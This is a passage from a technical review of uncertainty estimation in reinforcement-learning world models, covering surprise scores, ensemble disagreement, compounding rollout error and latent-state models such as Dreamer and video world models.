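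To get these figures, Mittag and colleagues compared each score with the score at the same time step in an unaltered copy of the episode. Scores often drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can seem to detect a change halfway through because its score is higher in the second half. When the researchers skipped this comparison and marked a fictitious change in unaltered episodes, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it.

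Their own detector compares how probable a transition is forwards and backwards in time. It had the highest average AUC, 0.958, but they recommend a version that uses only the forward probability, because it did about as well and raised alarms sooner. This version is an ordinary surprise score, adjusted for its normal value at each time step and averaged over 20 steps. At a medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the two-way detector's AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened its delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The gain in AUC is about as large as the detector's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each transition separately, so PEDM might do as well with the same averaging.

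### What a surprise score cannot detect

No surprise score can warn before the first bad transition. With the heavy boxes, an intervention had to come, on average, about 19 steps before the drop, and PEDM missed that deadline in 17 of 30 cases.

The residual also can't reveal that an action's effect has changed until the agent takes that action. Suppose the cart's motor can still push but no longer brake. While the agent accelerates, the model's predictions are right, so the residuals look normal. The fault appears only when the agent first tries to brake, perhaps in front of a wall. A careful operator would have the agent brake briefly while there is still room.

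A fault tied to one action can be hard to detect even when the agent takes that action regularly. Mittag and colleagues tested such a fault on Acrobot, where one action produced less movement than it normally would. The best of the 15 detectors had an AUC of only 0.65.

A large residual doesn't show whether the environment has changed or the model never learned that situation. Zollicoffer and colleagues saw this in a grid world where the agent had always walked through a door from left to right. They then disabled the goal and counted only contacts with it as real changes. The agent now also looked back at the door from the far side, a view that had always been possible but that it had rarely seen. The detector flagged that view as a change, and its accuracy was 0.49. When training started from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91.

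### Reading disagreement and surprise together

Disagreement can help with this last problem, because it shows whether the ensemble was unsure before the outcome arrived. Combining disagreement with surprise gives four cases. In the table, the ensemble always predicts 1.00 for the cart, with predicted noise of 0.05. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' means, and surprise is the prediction error divided by the total standard deviation.

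| Disagreement | Observed velocity | Surprise | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.014) | 1.02 | Low (0.4) | Familiar state, unchanged dynamics |
| Low (0.014) | 1.30 | High (5.8) | Changed dynamics |
| High (0.14) | 1.05 | Low (0.3) | Novel state, prediction about right |
| High (0.14) | 1.90 | High (6.0) | Novel state, model wrong |

The explanation matters because the remedies differ. If the state is new, the old data are still correct and the agent only needs more data, but if the dynamics have changed, some of the old data are wrong. Suppose the log holds 1,000 transitions from before the brake pad fell off, and the engineer adds 500 from afterwards and retrains. Every ensemble member now predicts the average, 1.10, and treats the difference between old and new outcomes as noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The real outcome of 1.30 is only 1.3 standard deviations from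 that prediction. Disagreement remains low and the alarm stops, although the prediction is still wrong by 0.20.

The case a transition falls into can also depend on how the engineer standardises the residual. When disagreement is high, an outcome of 1.30 is only two total standard deviations from the prediction, because the total includes the disagreement between ensemble members. If the engineer divides by the predicted noise alone, the same error is six standard deviations. The first method tests whether the error exceeds the ensemble's total uncertainty, and the second tests whether it exceeds ordinary noise.

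The second row of the table is the least reliable, because an error shared by the ensemble members can produce the same readings. The second motor near 1 metre per second produced exactly these numbers, although nothing had changed since training. A density score would distinguish that case from the lost brake pad, but it wouldn't help with the unrecorded slope.

When the brake pad falls off, surprise rises first, and disagreement rises later, once the cart reaches states that aren't in the log. An engineer who looks only at the later steps will see high values of both and conclude that the cart merely entered a novel state. If the dynamics change at a state that was already novel, the two scores can't reveal the change, because the model had no reliable prediction there even before the change.

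Merging the scores into one number discards this information. When Mittag and colleagues averaged their two-way detector's score with a density score, the AUC barely changed and the alarm came almost five steps later.

A faulty sensor can also produce low disagreement with high surprise. If the speedometer shows 1.30 while the cart is moving at 1.00, both scores are the same as when the brake pad is lost. But the agent should distrust the sensor in the first case and the model in the second.

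*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, introduces WISER, a method for handling faulty sensors. When the world model's surprise is unusually high, WISER searches for the subset of sensors whose readings produce the least surprise, and the agent acts on those. An agent with only one sensor can reject a badly corrupted image and use the model's prediction instead. In simulated driving, surprise grew with the amount of added noise, and agents with WISER kept more of their performance than the alternatives as sensors failed. The paper's project page also reports a test on Cosmos, a video prediction model, in which rejecting corrupted input raised its output's quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

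These tests corrupted the sensors but not the dynamics, and in the multi-sensor tests at least one sensor always worked. After a change in the dynamics, the same rule of minimising surprise could do harm. Suppose the cart has two speedometers, and one freezes at 1.00 just as the brake pad falls off. The working one shows 1.30, which is further from the model's prediction, so the rule would keep the frozen one.

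## Does one-step disagreement predict error over many steps?

An agent can compute disagreement at every step of a rollout, but each value covers only the next prediction. Suppose a push of 40 newtons has left the imagined cart moving at 2 metres per second, when the real one would have reached 0.6. The next push is 2 newtons, which adds 0.1 metres per second at either speed. The ensemble members agree on this and are correct, so the one-step error is zero. The accumulated error, which is the difference between the imagined state and the state the real cart would have reached, is still 1.4 metres per second.

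### How errors compound

Let eₖ be the accumulated error after k steps, with e₀ = 0. Each prediction adds a new error of at most ε. The environment also changes the old error. If two states lie a distance e apart, the same action leads to next states that lie at most Le apart, where L is a number called the Lipschitz constant. Together these give

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε.

The error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Over H steps the terms add up to

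e_H ≤ ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Hε when L = 1. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the bound for latent states, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a similar result to Asadi and colleagues in 2018. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
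| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1,378 |

In this proof, L is the environment's stretching factor, and ε must hold at the states that the rollout visits, including imagined ones. The same argument works with the environment and the model exchanged. If an engineer knows ε only at real states, for example from held-out recordings, then L must be the model's stretching factor.

The proof also fixes the actions in advance. When a policy chooses them, L depends on both the environment and the policy, and the cart's L can be any of the three values in the table. With a fixed sequence of pushes, a difference in speed neither grows nor shrinks, so L is 1. A policy that brakes with 2v newtons gives v′ = v − 0.1v = 0.9v, so L is 0.9. One that pushes forward with 2v newtons gives v′ = 1.1v, so L is 1.1. If the model overestimates the next velocity by 0.01 at every step, its error after 20 steps is 0.09 under the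 braking policy and 0.57 under the policy that pushes forward.

Disagreement contains no information about L because it compares predictions for a single state and action, and adding it up over a rollout doesn't fix this. Suppose the one-step errors are 0.02 under the braking policy and 0.01 under the accelerating one, always in the same direction, and the disagreement score equals the error at every step. Over 20 steps the scores add up to 0.40 and 0.20, but the accumulated errors are 0.18 and 0.57, so the summed scores rank the two rollouts in the wrong order. The sum also ignores when each error occurs. With L = 1.1, an error from the first of 20 steps grows to six times its original size by the end, while one from the last step hasn't grown at all.

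### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

The bound assumes that every new error adds to the earlier ones. With L = 1, a hundred errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1.0. If their directions are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. They cancel much less if they are even weakly correlated. If the errors at any two steps have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is 100 × 0.01² × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 0.109, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33.

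Model errors are likely to be correlated in time, because the network's parameters don't change during a rollout and neighbouring states are similar. An ensemble member that overestimates the effect of one forward push on the cart will probably overestimate the effect of the next.

### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

The three straight-line members from earlier, with slopes of 0.049, 0.050 and 0.051, illustrate the assumptions behind different ways of propagating uncertainty. The true slope is 0.050. For a push of 2 newtons, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.0016 metres per second. After 20 of these pushes in the same direction, the two outer members are each wrong by 0.04 metres per second. After ten pushes forward and ten back, the errors cancel, and every member correctly predicts that the cart has returned to its starting speed.

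| Method | Spread, 20 pushes forward | Spread, 10 forward and 10 back | Assumption about errors at different steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the average prediction back to every member | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | earlier errors leave no trace |
| Pick a new member at each step | 0.0073 | 0.0073 | independent |
| Moment matching | 0.0073 | 0.0073 | independent |
| Keep one member for the whole rollout | 0.033 | 0 | each member repeats its own mistakes |
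| Add up the one-step standard deviations | 0.033 | 0.033 | all in the same direction, with L = 1 |

Picking a new ensemble member at each step of a rollout turns a consistent mistake into random noise that mostly cancels. Keeping one member for the whole rollout treats each network as one possible version of the environment. Ni and colleagues do this in NEUBAY because their agent is supposed to learn to act well in whichever version turns out to be true. In a noisy environment, this approach requires several rollouts per member to separate disagreement between members from the environment's randomness.

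Moment matching replaces the predicted states after each step with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. If a step stretches differences by L, the variance V changes to

V′ = L²V + D + σ²,

where D is the disagreement and σ² the predicted noise, which is left out of the table. This method does account for L. But adding D afresh at every step treats the new error as independent of the old ones, and a single bell curve can't represent two separate outcomes, such as a slip and no slip.

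The last row resembles a reward penalty, which the agent sums along a rollout, discounting later terms. Infoprop also keeps a running total, but of entropies. Adding variances instead of standard deviations and taking the square root at the end gives 0.0073 again, so the choice of what to add involves an assumption about correlation.

Keeping one member gives the right answer in both columns here, but it can't reveal a shared error. If all three slopes were too high by 0.002, none of the values in the table would change.

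### RWM-U and rollouts on real robots

Li, Krause and Hutter designed RWM-U, the model of the four-legged robot ANYmal that Singh tested, for rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. During training, RWM-U receives 32 recorded steps and then predicts the next eight from its own outputs, and the loss compares all eight predictions with the recording. The network therefore learns to predict from slightly wrong inputs, whereas many world models learn only from recorded inputs, a method called teacher forcing. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, processes the history, and five small output networks then form the ensemble.

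To train a policy, the program runs 4,096 imagined robots in parallel for 100 steps at a time and subtracts λ times the disagreement from the reward at each step. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed under the real dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, the robots often stood still or barely moved. Setting λ to 1 worked best. Policies trained this way walked on the real ANYmal and on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

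The next table gives scores on the real ANYmal for different mixtures of simulated and real training data. The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained by trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

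Li, Krause and Hutter attribute the drop in the last two rows to a lack of variety in real recordings, which seldom include risky behaviour such as falls. An ensemble can't learn what happens in a fall from data that contain no falls, even if the data are realistic.

They also report that disagreement followed the trend of the prediction error, and that the model propagates uncertainty effectively over long horizons. The first claim agrees with the rank correlation of 0.90 that Singh measured. The second does not hold for rollouts in the released evaluation program, which feeds the average prediction back to every member, as in the first row of the cart's table. At 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent of errors lay within one standard deviation, instead of the expected 68 per cent. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33 per cent, and the gap between disagreement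 and error shrank by about three quarters on a logarithmic scale. In new ensembles of three fully separate networks, tested on recordings held out of training, the share was still only 48 per cent. Singh did not test the program that generates the policy's training data, which instead keeps one member per imagined robot.

Singh also compared teacher forcing with RWM-U's training method, holding out each of the ten recorded episodes once. After 368 steps, the error with teacher forcing was 5.9 times as large, and RWM-U's method did better on all ten episodes. After one step, teacher forcing was slightly more accurate on average over short stretches of data, but it did better on only six of the ten episodes. An engineer who chose the model with the lower one-step error could therefore get much larger errors over many steps. Singh trained on 0.13 per cent as much data as the original, so the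 size of the gap may differ in the full system.

### Cutting rollouts short

MBPO (2019) limits compounding error by branching short rollouts from recorded states. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, stopping after 5 steps instead of 20 lowers the bound from 0.57 to 0.06. Rollouts can start from any recorded state, so the agent still trains on states that occur late in an episode. The designer sets a schedule that lengthens rollouts as training goes on, and all rollouts at a given stage have the same maximum length, regardless of how accurate the model is in the states they reach.

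*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) replaced the schedule with a disagreement threshold. Its algorithm, MACURA, runs many rollouts in parallel and computes the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence after the first prediction of each. It takes the 95th percentile of these scores, averages it with the percentiles from earlier batches, and multiplies the result by a constant ξ to get the threshold κ. MACURA ends a rollout at the first step whose score reaches κ and discards that step. The first predictions start from real states, so κ reflects how much the members normally disagree there.

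MACURA still needs a cap of ten steps, and its theory explains why. If Δ is the largest total variation distance between model and environment in the region that the rollouts may visit, the policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus

2r_max Σ γᵗ(t + 1)Δ,

where r_max is the largest possible reward and the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The real and imagined rollouts separate with a probability of at most Δ at each step, so by step t they have separated with a probability of at most (t + 1)Δ. With γ close to 1, the sum is about 55Δ for 10 steps and 5,050Δ for 100. The threshold is meant to limit Δ but not the number of steps. L doesn't appear, because total variation measures only how likely the rollouts are to have separated, not how far apart they are.

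MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots, but it needed a moderate ξ. On a simulated humanoid, a large ξ let the agent exploit the model, and a very small one also made learning unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the strict thresholds set by a very small ξ left the agent with too narrow a range of data.

### Comparing value estimates from different depths

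A planner often cares about a long rollout only because of the return it predicts. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty in that return with a single model and a single value network. The agent can estimate a state's value directly with the network, or it can predict k steps with the model and use the network only for what comes after:

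v̂ₖ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ v̂(sₖ).

If the model and the value network are both correct, the estimates v̂ₖ are the same for every k. The score is their standard deviation over k = 0 to n.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever and γ is 0.9, so the true value is 10. The value network predicts this correctly, but the model predicts a reward of only 0.8. The estimates for k = 0 to 5 then fall from 10 to 9.18, and their standard deviation, which is the score, is 0.28. This score reflects several steps at once and is in units of reward, so it ignores errors in parts of the state that don't affect the return. But if the agent trains its value network entirely inside the same faulty model, the network learns a value of 8. Every estimate is then 8 and the score is zero, although the true value is 10.

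In tests on five video games, the score was higher on unseen levels than on training levels, and it fell as the number of training levels rose. Filos and colleagues also used the score as an exploration bonus for Dreamer on a simulated walking robot that received no reward for small successes. Plain Dreamer reached 570 out of a possible 1,000. Planning with the average of the estimates raised this to 690, and adding the bonus raised it to 1,000. The gain from the bonus suggests that the score contained useful information about where to explore, though each figure comes from only three runs. A bonus based on an ensemble of world models reached 730.

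Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, combine the value estimates from different depths instead of comparing them. They use ensembles of models and value networks to calculate a mean and variance at each depth, then weight each mean by the inverse of its variance. They explicitly assume that, given the true value, the errors at different depths are independent. Under that assumption, eleven estimates with a standard deviation of 1 each combine into one with a standard deviation of 0.30. But estimates from nine and ten steps of the same rollout share nine predicted steps, so an early model error affects both. If all eleven estimates had the same error, the standard deviation of the combined estimate should still be 1. The method subtracts a multiple of the calculated standard deviation to make the estimate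 conservative, so it would subtract too little.

### Drift and spikes

A one-step score is more useful if the accumulated error comes from a few large mistakes than if it comes from many small ones. In the rollouts that Lu and colleagues replayed, large one-step errors came in short spikes. A spike can affect the rest of the rollout. If the cart's speed is wrong by 1.4 after a push of 40 newtons, the error stays at 1.4 with L = 1 but shrinks to 0.17 over the next 20 steps with L = 0.9. A detector that catches the spike can end the rollout before the error carries into later steps. It is much less likely to catch a steady drift of 0.01 per step, because no single step looks unusual.

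Ni and colleagues compared one-step disagreement directly with accumulated error. They trained models on six logs, started each rollout from a recorded state, applied the recorded actions for the whole episode, and compared the imagined states with the recorded ones. They tested each model on recordings from three kinds of policy, for 18 tests in total. The rank correlation between disagreement and accumulated error was 0.80 in one test on HalfCheetah, but below 0.6 in five of the 18. The step count alone may explain part of this correlation.

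The largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18 tests when the model had no layer normalisation, and in none when it did. Layer normalisation limits how far a single prediction can move the state, so the imagined state's distance from its starting point can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially.

NEUBAY uses disagreement only to decide when to stop a rollout, and Ni and colleagues argue that a mediocre ranking is good enough for this, as long as the severe errors lie above the threshold. In their tests, a threshold set at the highest disagreement in the logged data reliably separated the severe errors from the rest. Stopping there also raised the agent's average score on the 12 D4RL datasets from 70.6, with every rollout fixed at 256 steps, to 80.1, a smaller gain than one might expect.

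A one-step score is also enough when L is clearly below 1. The accumulated error then never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout, so bounding the one-step error also bounds the total. An agent that replans after every real observation restarts from a state without accumulated error, so it needs the model to be accurate only over its planning horizon. In longer rollouts with L at or above 1, the designer has to carry the uncertainty from step to step or limit the number of steps. Even then, disagreement can fall while the accumulated error grows, as Berger and colleagues saw in models trained on images.

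## Do the signals still work in world models trained from pixels?

Many agents receive camera images instead of measured speeds and positions. Their world models predict a latent state, a compact code that an encoder computes from the images. The members of an ensemble can still disagree about the next latent state, but their disagreement is harder to interpret because that state is the output of a trained network.

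### How Dreamer imagines

Suppose the cart has no speedometer, and the agent watches it through a camera beside the track. One image shows where the cart is but not how fast it is moving, so the model needs a memory. The recurrent state-space model (RSSM), on which the Dreamer agents are built, has a latent state with two parts. A recurrent network updates the memory h at every step, and the model draws the second part, z, from a learned distribution. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, describe the version in DreamerV3:

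hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).

Here a is the action and x is the image. The distribution q, which includes the encoder, estimates z after the image arrives, while the transition model p estimates z before it arrives. A decoder reconstructs the image from h and z, and another network predicts the reward from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the reward prediction error and the KL divergence between q and p, so the transition model learns to predict what the encoder will infer from the next image.

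While the agent acts in the environment, each new image corrects the latent state. If the model predicts that the cart is ten centimetres short of its position in the image, q moves the estimate towards that position. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts, which have no images to correct errors. At each imagined step, the program draws ẑ from p and feeds it into the next step.

### Latent disagreement

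*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which brought ensemble disagreement to world models trained from pixels. It trains several small networks, called heads, alongside a single world model. From the current latent state and the action, each head predicts the encoder's output for the next image. The agent is rewarded for exploring according to the disagreement score, which is the variance of the heads' predicted means. The heads add little computation because they are small and predict only one step.

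In PETS, the same networks generate the rollout and provide the predictions that the designer compares. Here the RSSM's transition model generates the rollout, and the heads only provide a score. The heads could all agree on the correct outcome while the transition model predicts a different one.

Later researchers have tried other targets for the heads. In *InDRiVE* (2025), which trains driving agents, the heads predict DreamerV3's discrete latent state, which has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The score is the average variance over all 1,024 entries. Liu, Peng and colleagues tried predicting each part of the latent state but got the best performance with Plan2Explore's target, the encoder's output for the next image.

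### What changes when the state is learned

The correct latent state depends on the encoder, unlike a cart's velocity, which is the same whatever the model does. In the extreme case, an encoder could give every image the same code. Every head would then predict the next code perfectly, and disagreement would be zero everywhere. Dreamer's decoder works against this collapse because it can't reconstruct different images from one code. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that LeWorldModel, which has no decoder, adds a term to its loss instead. DINO-WM avoids the problem by keeping a pretrained encoder fixed.

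Even without a collapse, training can make the codes easier to predict instead of improving the predictions. *InDRiVE* therefore prevents the heads' training from changing the world model. Otherwise the encoder could learn codes on which the heads agree, and their disagreement score would fall even though the agent had learned nothing new about driving.

All the heads also share one encoder. Suppose a wet patch on the track covers only a few pixels, and the encoder leaves it out. The latent state is then the same whether the track is wet or dry, so the heads can't disagree about whether the wheels will slip.

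The encoder can also give an unfamiliar image a familiar code. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes this failure in a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated tasks. When the model encodes and decodes an image of a new maze, the reconstruction can show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. This error exists before the model predicts anything. Ensemble heads that receive the code of a familiar maze are unlikely to disagree, but comparing the reconstruction with the camera image would reveal the mistake.

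Distances between latent states have no physical unit. A latent error of 0.5 could mean that the cart is a metre from its predicted position or that a shadow has moved. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tested whether a smaller latent error means a closer physical match. For recorded actions, the researchers searched for alternatives whose predicted latent states were closer to the recorded outcome than the model's prediction for the recorded action. They then ran these alternatives in the simulator from the same starting states. On average the alternatives missed the recorded outcome, which the recorded action would have reproduced exactly. So an engineer who can tolerate a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second can't translate that limit directly into a latent threshold.

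### Biased Dreams: disagreement falls while error grows

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether latent disagreement tracks the error that builds up in imagination. They trained agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs of a million steps per task: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a cheetah, hopping on one leg and running on two legs. They tested the original RSSM and a version with discrete latent variables. They trained five heads alongside each model and measured the heads' disagreement with the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence.

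To measure the error in physical terms, the researchers added a second decoder that recovers the robot's body positions from the latent state. The extra decoder hardly affected the agents' performance. They then ran each rollout's actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between the recovered and simulated positions.

For each training run, they picked ten familiar starting states, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest. They generated ten 50-step rollouts from each state with no new images, and ten more in which a new image corrected the latent state before every prediction.

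When the model received new images, its predictions from familiar states remained accurate, and its initially large error from unfamiliar states shrank. When it imagined ahead without new images, the error grew from both kinds of starting state, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it began high and soon fell to the same level. The discrete version behaved similarly.

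Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers selected the unfamiliar states for their extreme disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The familiar states provide stronger evidence. They were selected for low disagreement, so it should have risen afterwards, but it stayed low while the error grew. The position decoder is imperfect, but it probably doesn't account for the growing error, because it recovered accurate positions when the model received images.

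Over 5,000 rollouts per task, the model also systematically overestimated rewards in pure imagination, although it predicted them accurately when it received images. Dreamer learns its policy from imagined rewards, so it can come to prefer behaviour that looks good only in the model, without high disagreement to reveal the error.

### The pull towards familiar states

Berger and colleagues propose that the transition model pulls rollouts towards latent states that were common in training. Suppose the cart's camera model was trained only on speeds up to 3 metres per second. The agent starts a rollout with the cart coasting at 6 metres per second. Each prediction moves the imagined speed a fifth of the way back to 3, while the real cart keeps coasting at 6.

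| Step | Imagined speed | Error of this one prediction | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3.98 | 0.25 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.08 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 3.03 | 0.01 | 2.97 |

Even if disagreement matched the one-step error perfectly, it would fall from 0.60 to 0.01 here while the imagined cart ended up almost 3 metres per second too slow. The low disagreement would correctly reflect the model's accuracy at 3 metres per second, but the real cart is travelling faster than that.

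The evidence for this pull comes from plots in which the researchers compressed the latent states into two dimensions and drew arrows showing how they typically moved from one step to the next. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of familiar ones. In the same kind of plot for Infoprop's probabilistic ensemble, which predicts the measured state of a similar running robot, the rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable. The researchers describe these results as "observations rather than definitive findings" because the analysis is qualitative. The plots also show only the best training run for each task.

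The policy may cause part of the pull, because a trained policy steers a stumbling robot back toward its usual gait. But it can't explain all of it, since the same actions did not take the simulated robot to the imagined positions. Berger and colleagues suspect that the pull comes from how these models learn their latent states. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it.

### Where latent disagreement has helped

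Liu, Peng and colleagues used latent disagreement in DreamerV3 for two purposes at once. Their agent receives the variance of five heads as an exploration reward, and it also discards doubtful rollouts before learning from them. For each imagined step t, the program keeps a running mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the score over many rollouts. It flags a state when

u > μₜ + 2σₜ,

and discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. This lets a rollout pass through a few uncertain states, which the agent may need for exploration.

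The next table compares the method with plain DreamerV3 and with HarmonyDream, the strongest competitor on these measures. The driving results are from the CARLA simulator after 100,000 training steps, and the control results are from after a million steps. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Measure | DreamerV3 | HarmonyDream | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving, reward | 375 | 413 | 476 |
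| Highway driving, metres travelled | 391 | 426 | 502 |
| Six control tasks, average score | 456.5 | 542.3 | 607.9 |

The method also scored highest on four of five Atari games. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose games on which DreamerV3 struggles and control tasks on which it does much worse from images than from measured states. On the highway, the new agent had a higher crash intensity than DreamerV3 (3,064 versus 2,449), but it also drove further.

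In the driving task, the exploration reward and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, and the combination did best. But the study reports no systematic comparison of disagreement with model error, and no test that discards the same number of rollouts at random. The higher rewards therefore don't show that the discarded rollouts were the inaccurate ones.

These results are compatible with *Biased Dreams*. When the agent explores, it soon receives real images, so the score only has to identify places where the next prediction is doubtful. The filter compares each rollout with others at the same depth, so it can detect an unusually uncertain one. If all rollouts drift towards familiar states together, none stands out. A rollout can also pass the filter if it starts in an unfamiliar state and soon leaves it. If three of its 15 states are flagged, it stays below the limit of a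 quarter, and the agent learns from everything it imagined afterwards.

Liu, Peng and colleagues found that average disagreement rose with imagination depth on all four of their benchmarks, whereas Berger and colleagues found that it stayed low and stable when imagination started from familiar states. This difference remains unexplained. The two studies' ensemble heads had different targets, and Liu, Peng and colleagues also rewarded their agents for seeking disagreement. Either could matter, but neither study varied these choices while measuring the physical error. Vakalis likewise found that disagreement in DreamerV3 ranks errors only near the training data.

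### Video models that estimate their own errors

Some world models generate videos of what will happen if a robot carries out a sequence of actions. They often have billions of parameters, so training an ensemble of them is rarely practical. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead attach a small network, called a probe, to a single video model. For each element of the latent video, the probe estimates the probability that the error is below a chosen limit.

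The researchers train the probe on recorded videos, where they can check each prediction. If y is 1 for an accurate element and 0 for a wrong one, one version of the loss is the Brier score, (q − y)². For elements that are accurate with probability p, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = p. An honest probability is therefore the cheapest answer, at least on data like those used in training.

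A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the elements to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the assigned probability and the share of elements that are accurate. It was 0.07 on test videos from DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. The researchers also recorded 50 new trajectories with a real arm, changing the background, lighting, clutter, target object or appearance of the gripper. The error rose to 0.10 on these, so the probabilities remained fairly accurate on average even though the videos became worse.

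A well-calibrated probe can still fail to find the errors. If 80 per cent of elements are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell accurate elements from inaccurate ones. The correlation between confidence and error should be strongly negative, but for two versions of the probe it was only −0.37 and −0.17 on Bridge, another set of robot recordings, and −0.15 on DROID. A third version, which sorted errors into size classes, was more confident where the error was larger. This pattern reversed only when the researchers restricted the analysis to small errors.

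Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same model with different random noise and measured the variance across them. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, compared with −0.36 for the probe, so it tracked the error slightly more closely but required much more computation. However, all the videos came from one set of parameters, so the variance mixes uncertainty about how the robot will affect its surroundings with randomness in the generator, and it can miss any error that the model makes every time. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee for their probe holds only within the training distribution.

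*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the probe to another video model and tested it on 50 robot manipulation tasks. The rank correlation between the probe's estimated risk and the latent error was 0.54 for single image patches, 0.59 for frames and 0.60 for tasks. In detecting the worst 5 per cent of patches, the probe had an AUC of 0.76 and an average precision of 0.15, three times the chance level. The overlap between the patches rated riskiest and the worst patches was 0.13 (patches in both sets divided by patches in either). For sets of equal size, this means that only about 23 per cent of the flagged patches were among the worst.

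The probe was more useful for choosing training data. Liu, Wu and colleagues gave tasks with higher estimated risk a larger share of a fixed data budget, drew recordings at random within each task, and retrained the model. On eight of nine quality measures, this worked better than choosing the recordings with the largest measured errors. The second method used the true errors, so the result suggests that a varied selection mattered more than locating each error precisely. The researchers leave to future work a closer evaluation along free-running rollouts, where the pull towards familiar states could appear.

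Hansen and Wang use no additional network. One of their scores decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original latent state. Another generates the next latent state several times with different noise and measures the variance. A third measures how much the prediction keeps changing during the generator's last internal steps. All three increase when the scene contains a lot of motion, so the researchers divide them by the typical change between consecutive frames.

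On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the training tasks, all three scores tracked the error of the resulting rollouts. However, the first score may miss an error if the model predicts a familiar maze that isn't the real one, because decoding and encoding might barely change the image. Using the scores as exploration rewards also helped the model adapt to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. In this use, the agent again gets real images that can correct the model.

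### Frozen encoders and real outcomes

A frozen encoder gives the world model a fixed target, but the model can still make plausible mistakes. Alrasheed and colleagues studied such mistakes in DINO-WM. In one example, the imagined agent had drifted by step 17 to a part of the maze that the real agent never visited, although the predicted latent state still looked ordinary. They found that some of the error moves the prediction from one valid latent state towards another, so a density score that judges only whether the predicted state looks realistic can't detect it.

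Their own score also shows which image patches are likely to be wrong. The 20 per cent of patches with the highest scores contained about a third of the total error in single predictions and over 80 per cent in long rollouts, so the errors became easier to locate as they grew.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested a released DINO-WM model on 192 recorded transitions of a real Franka robot arm. The researchers measured how far each predicted latent state lay from the encoder's output for the next camera image, and chose a radius that should contain 90 per cent of these errors. Large arm movements usually produced larger errors. When the test sample had a higher share of large movements than the sample used to choose the radius, only 55 per cent of errors fell within it. Giving large movements more weight when choosing the radius raised this to 91 per cent. The model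 and the recorded outcomes stayed the same throughout, so a change in the robot's choice of actions is enough to invalidate an error estimate. The study covered only single-step predictions, and it simulated the change of policy by resampling the recordings.

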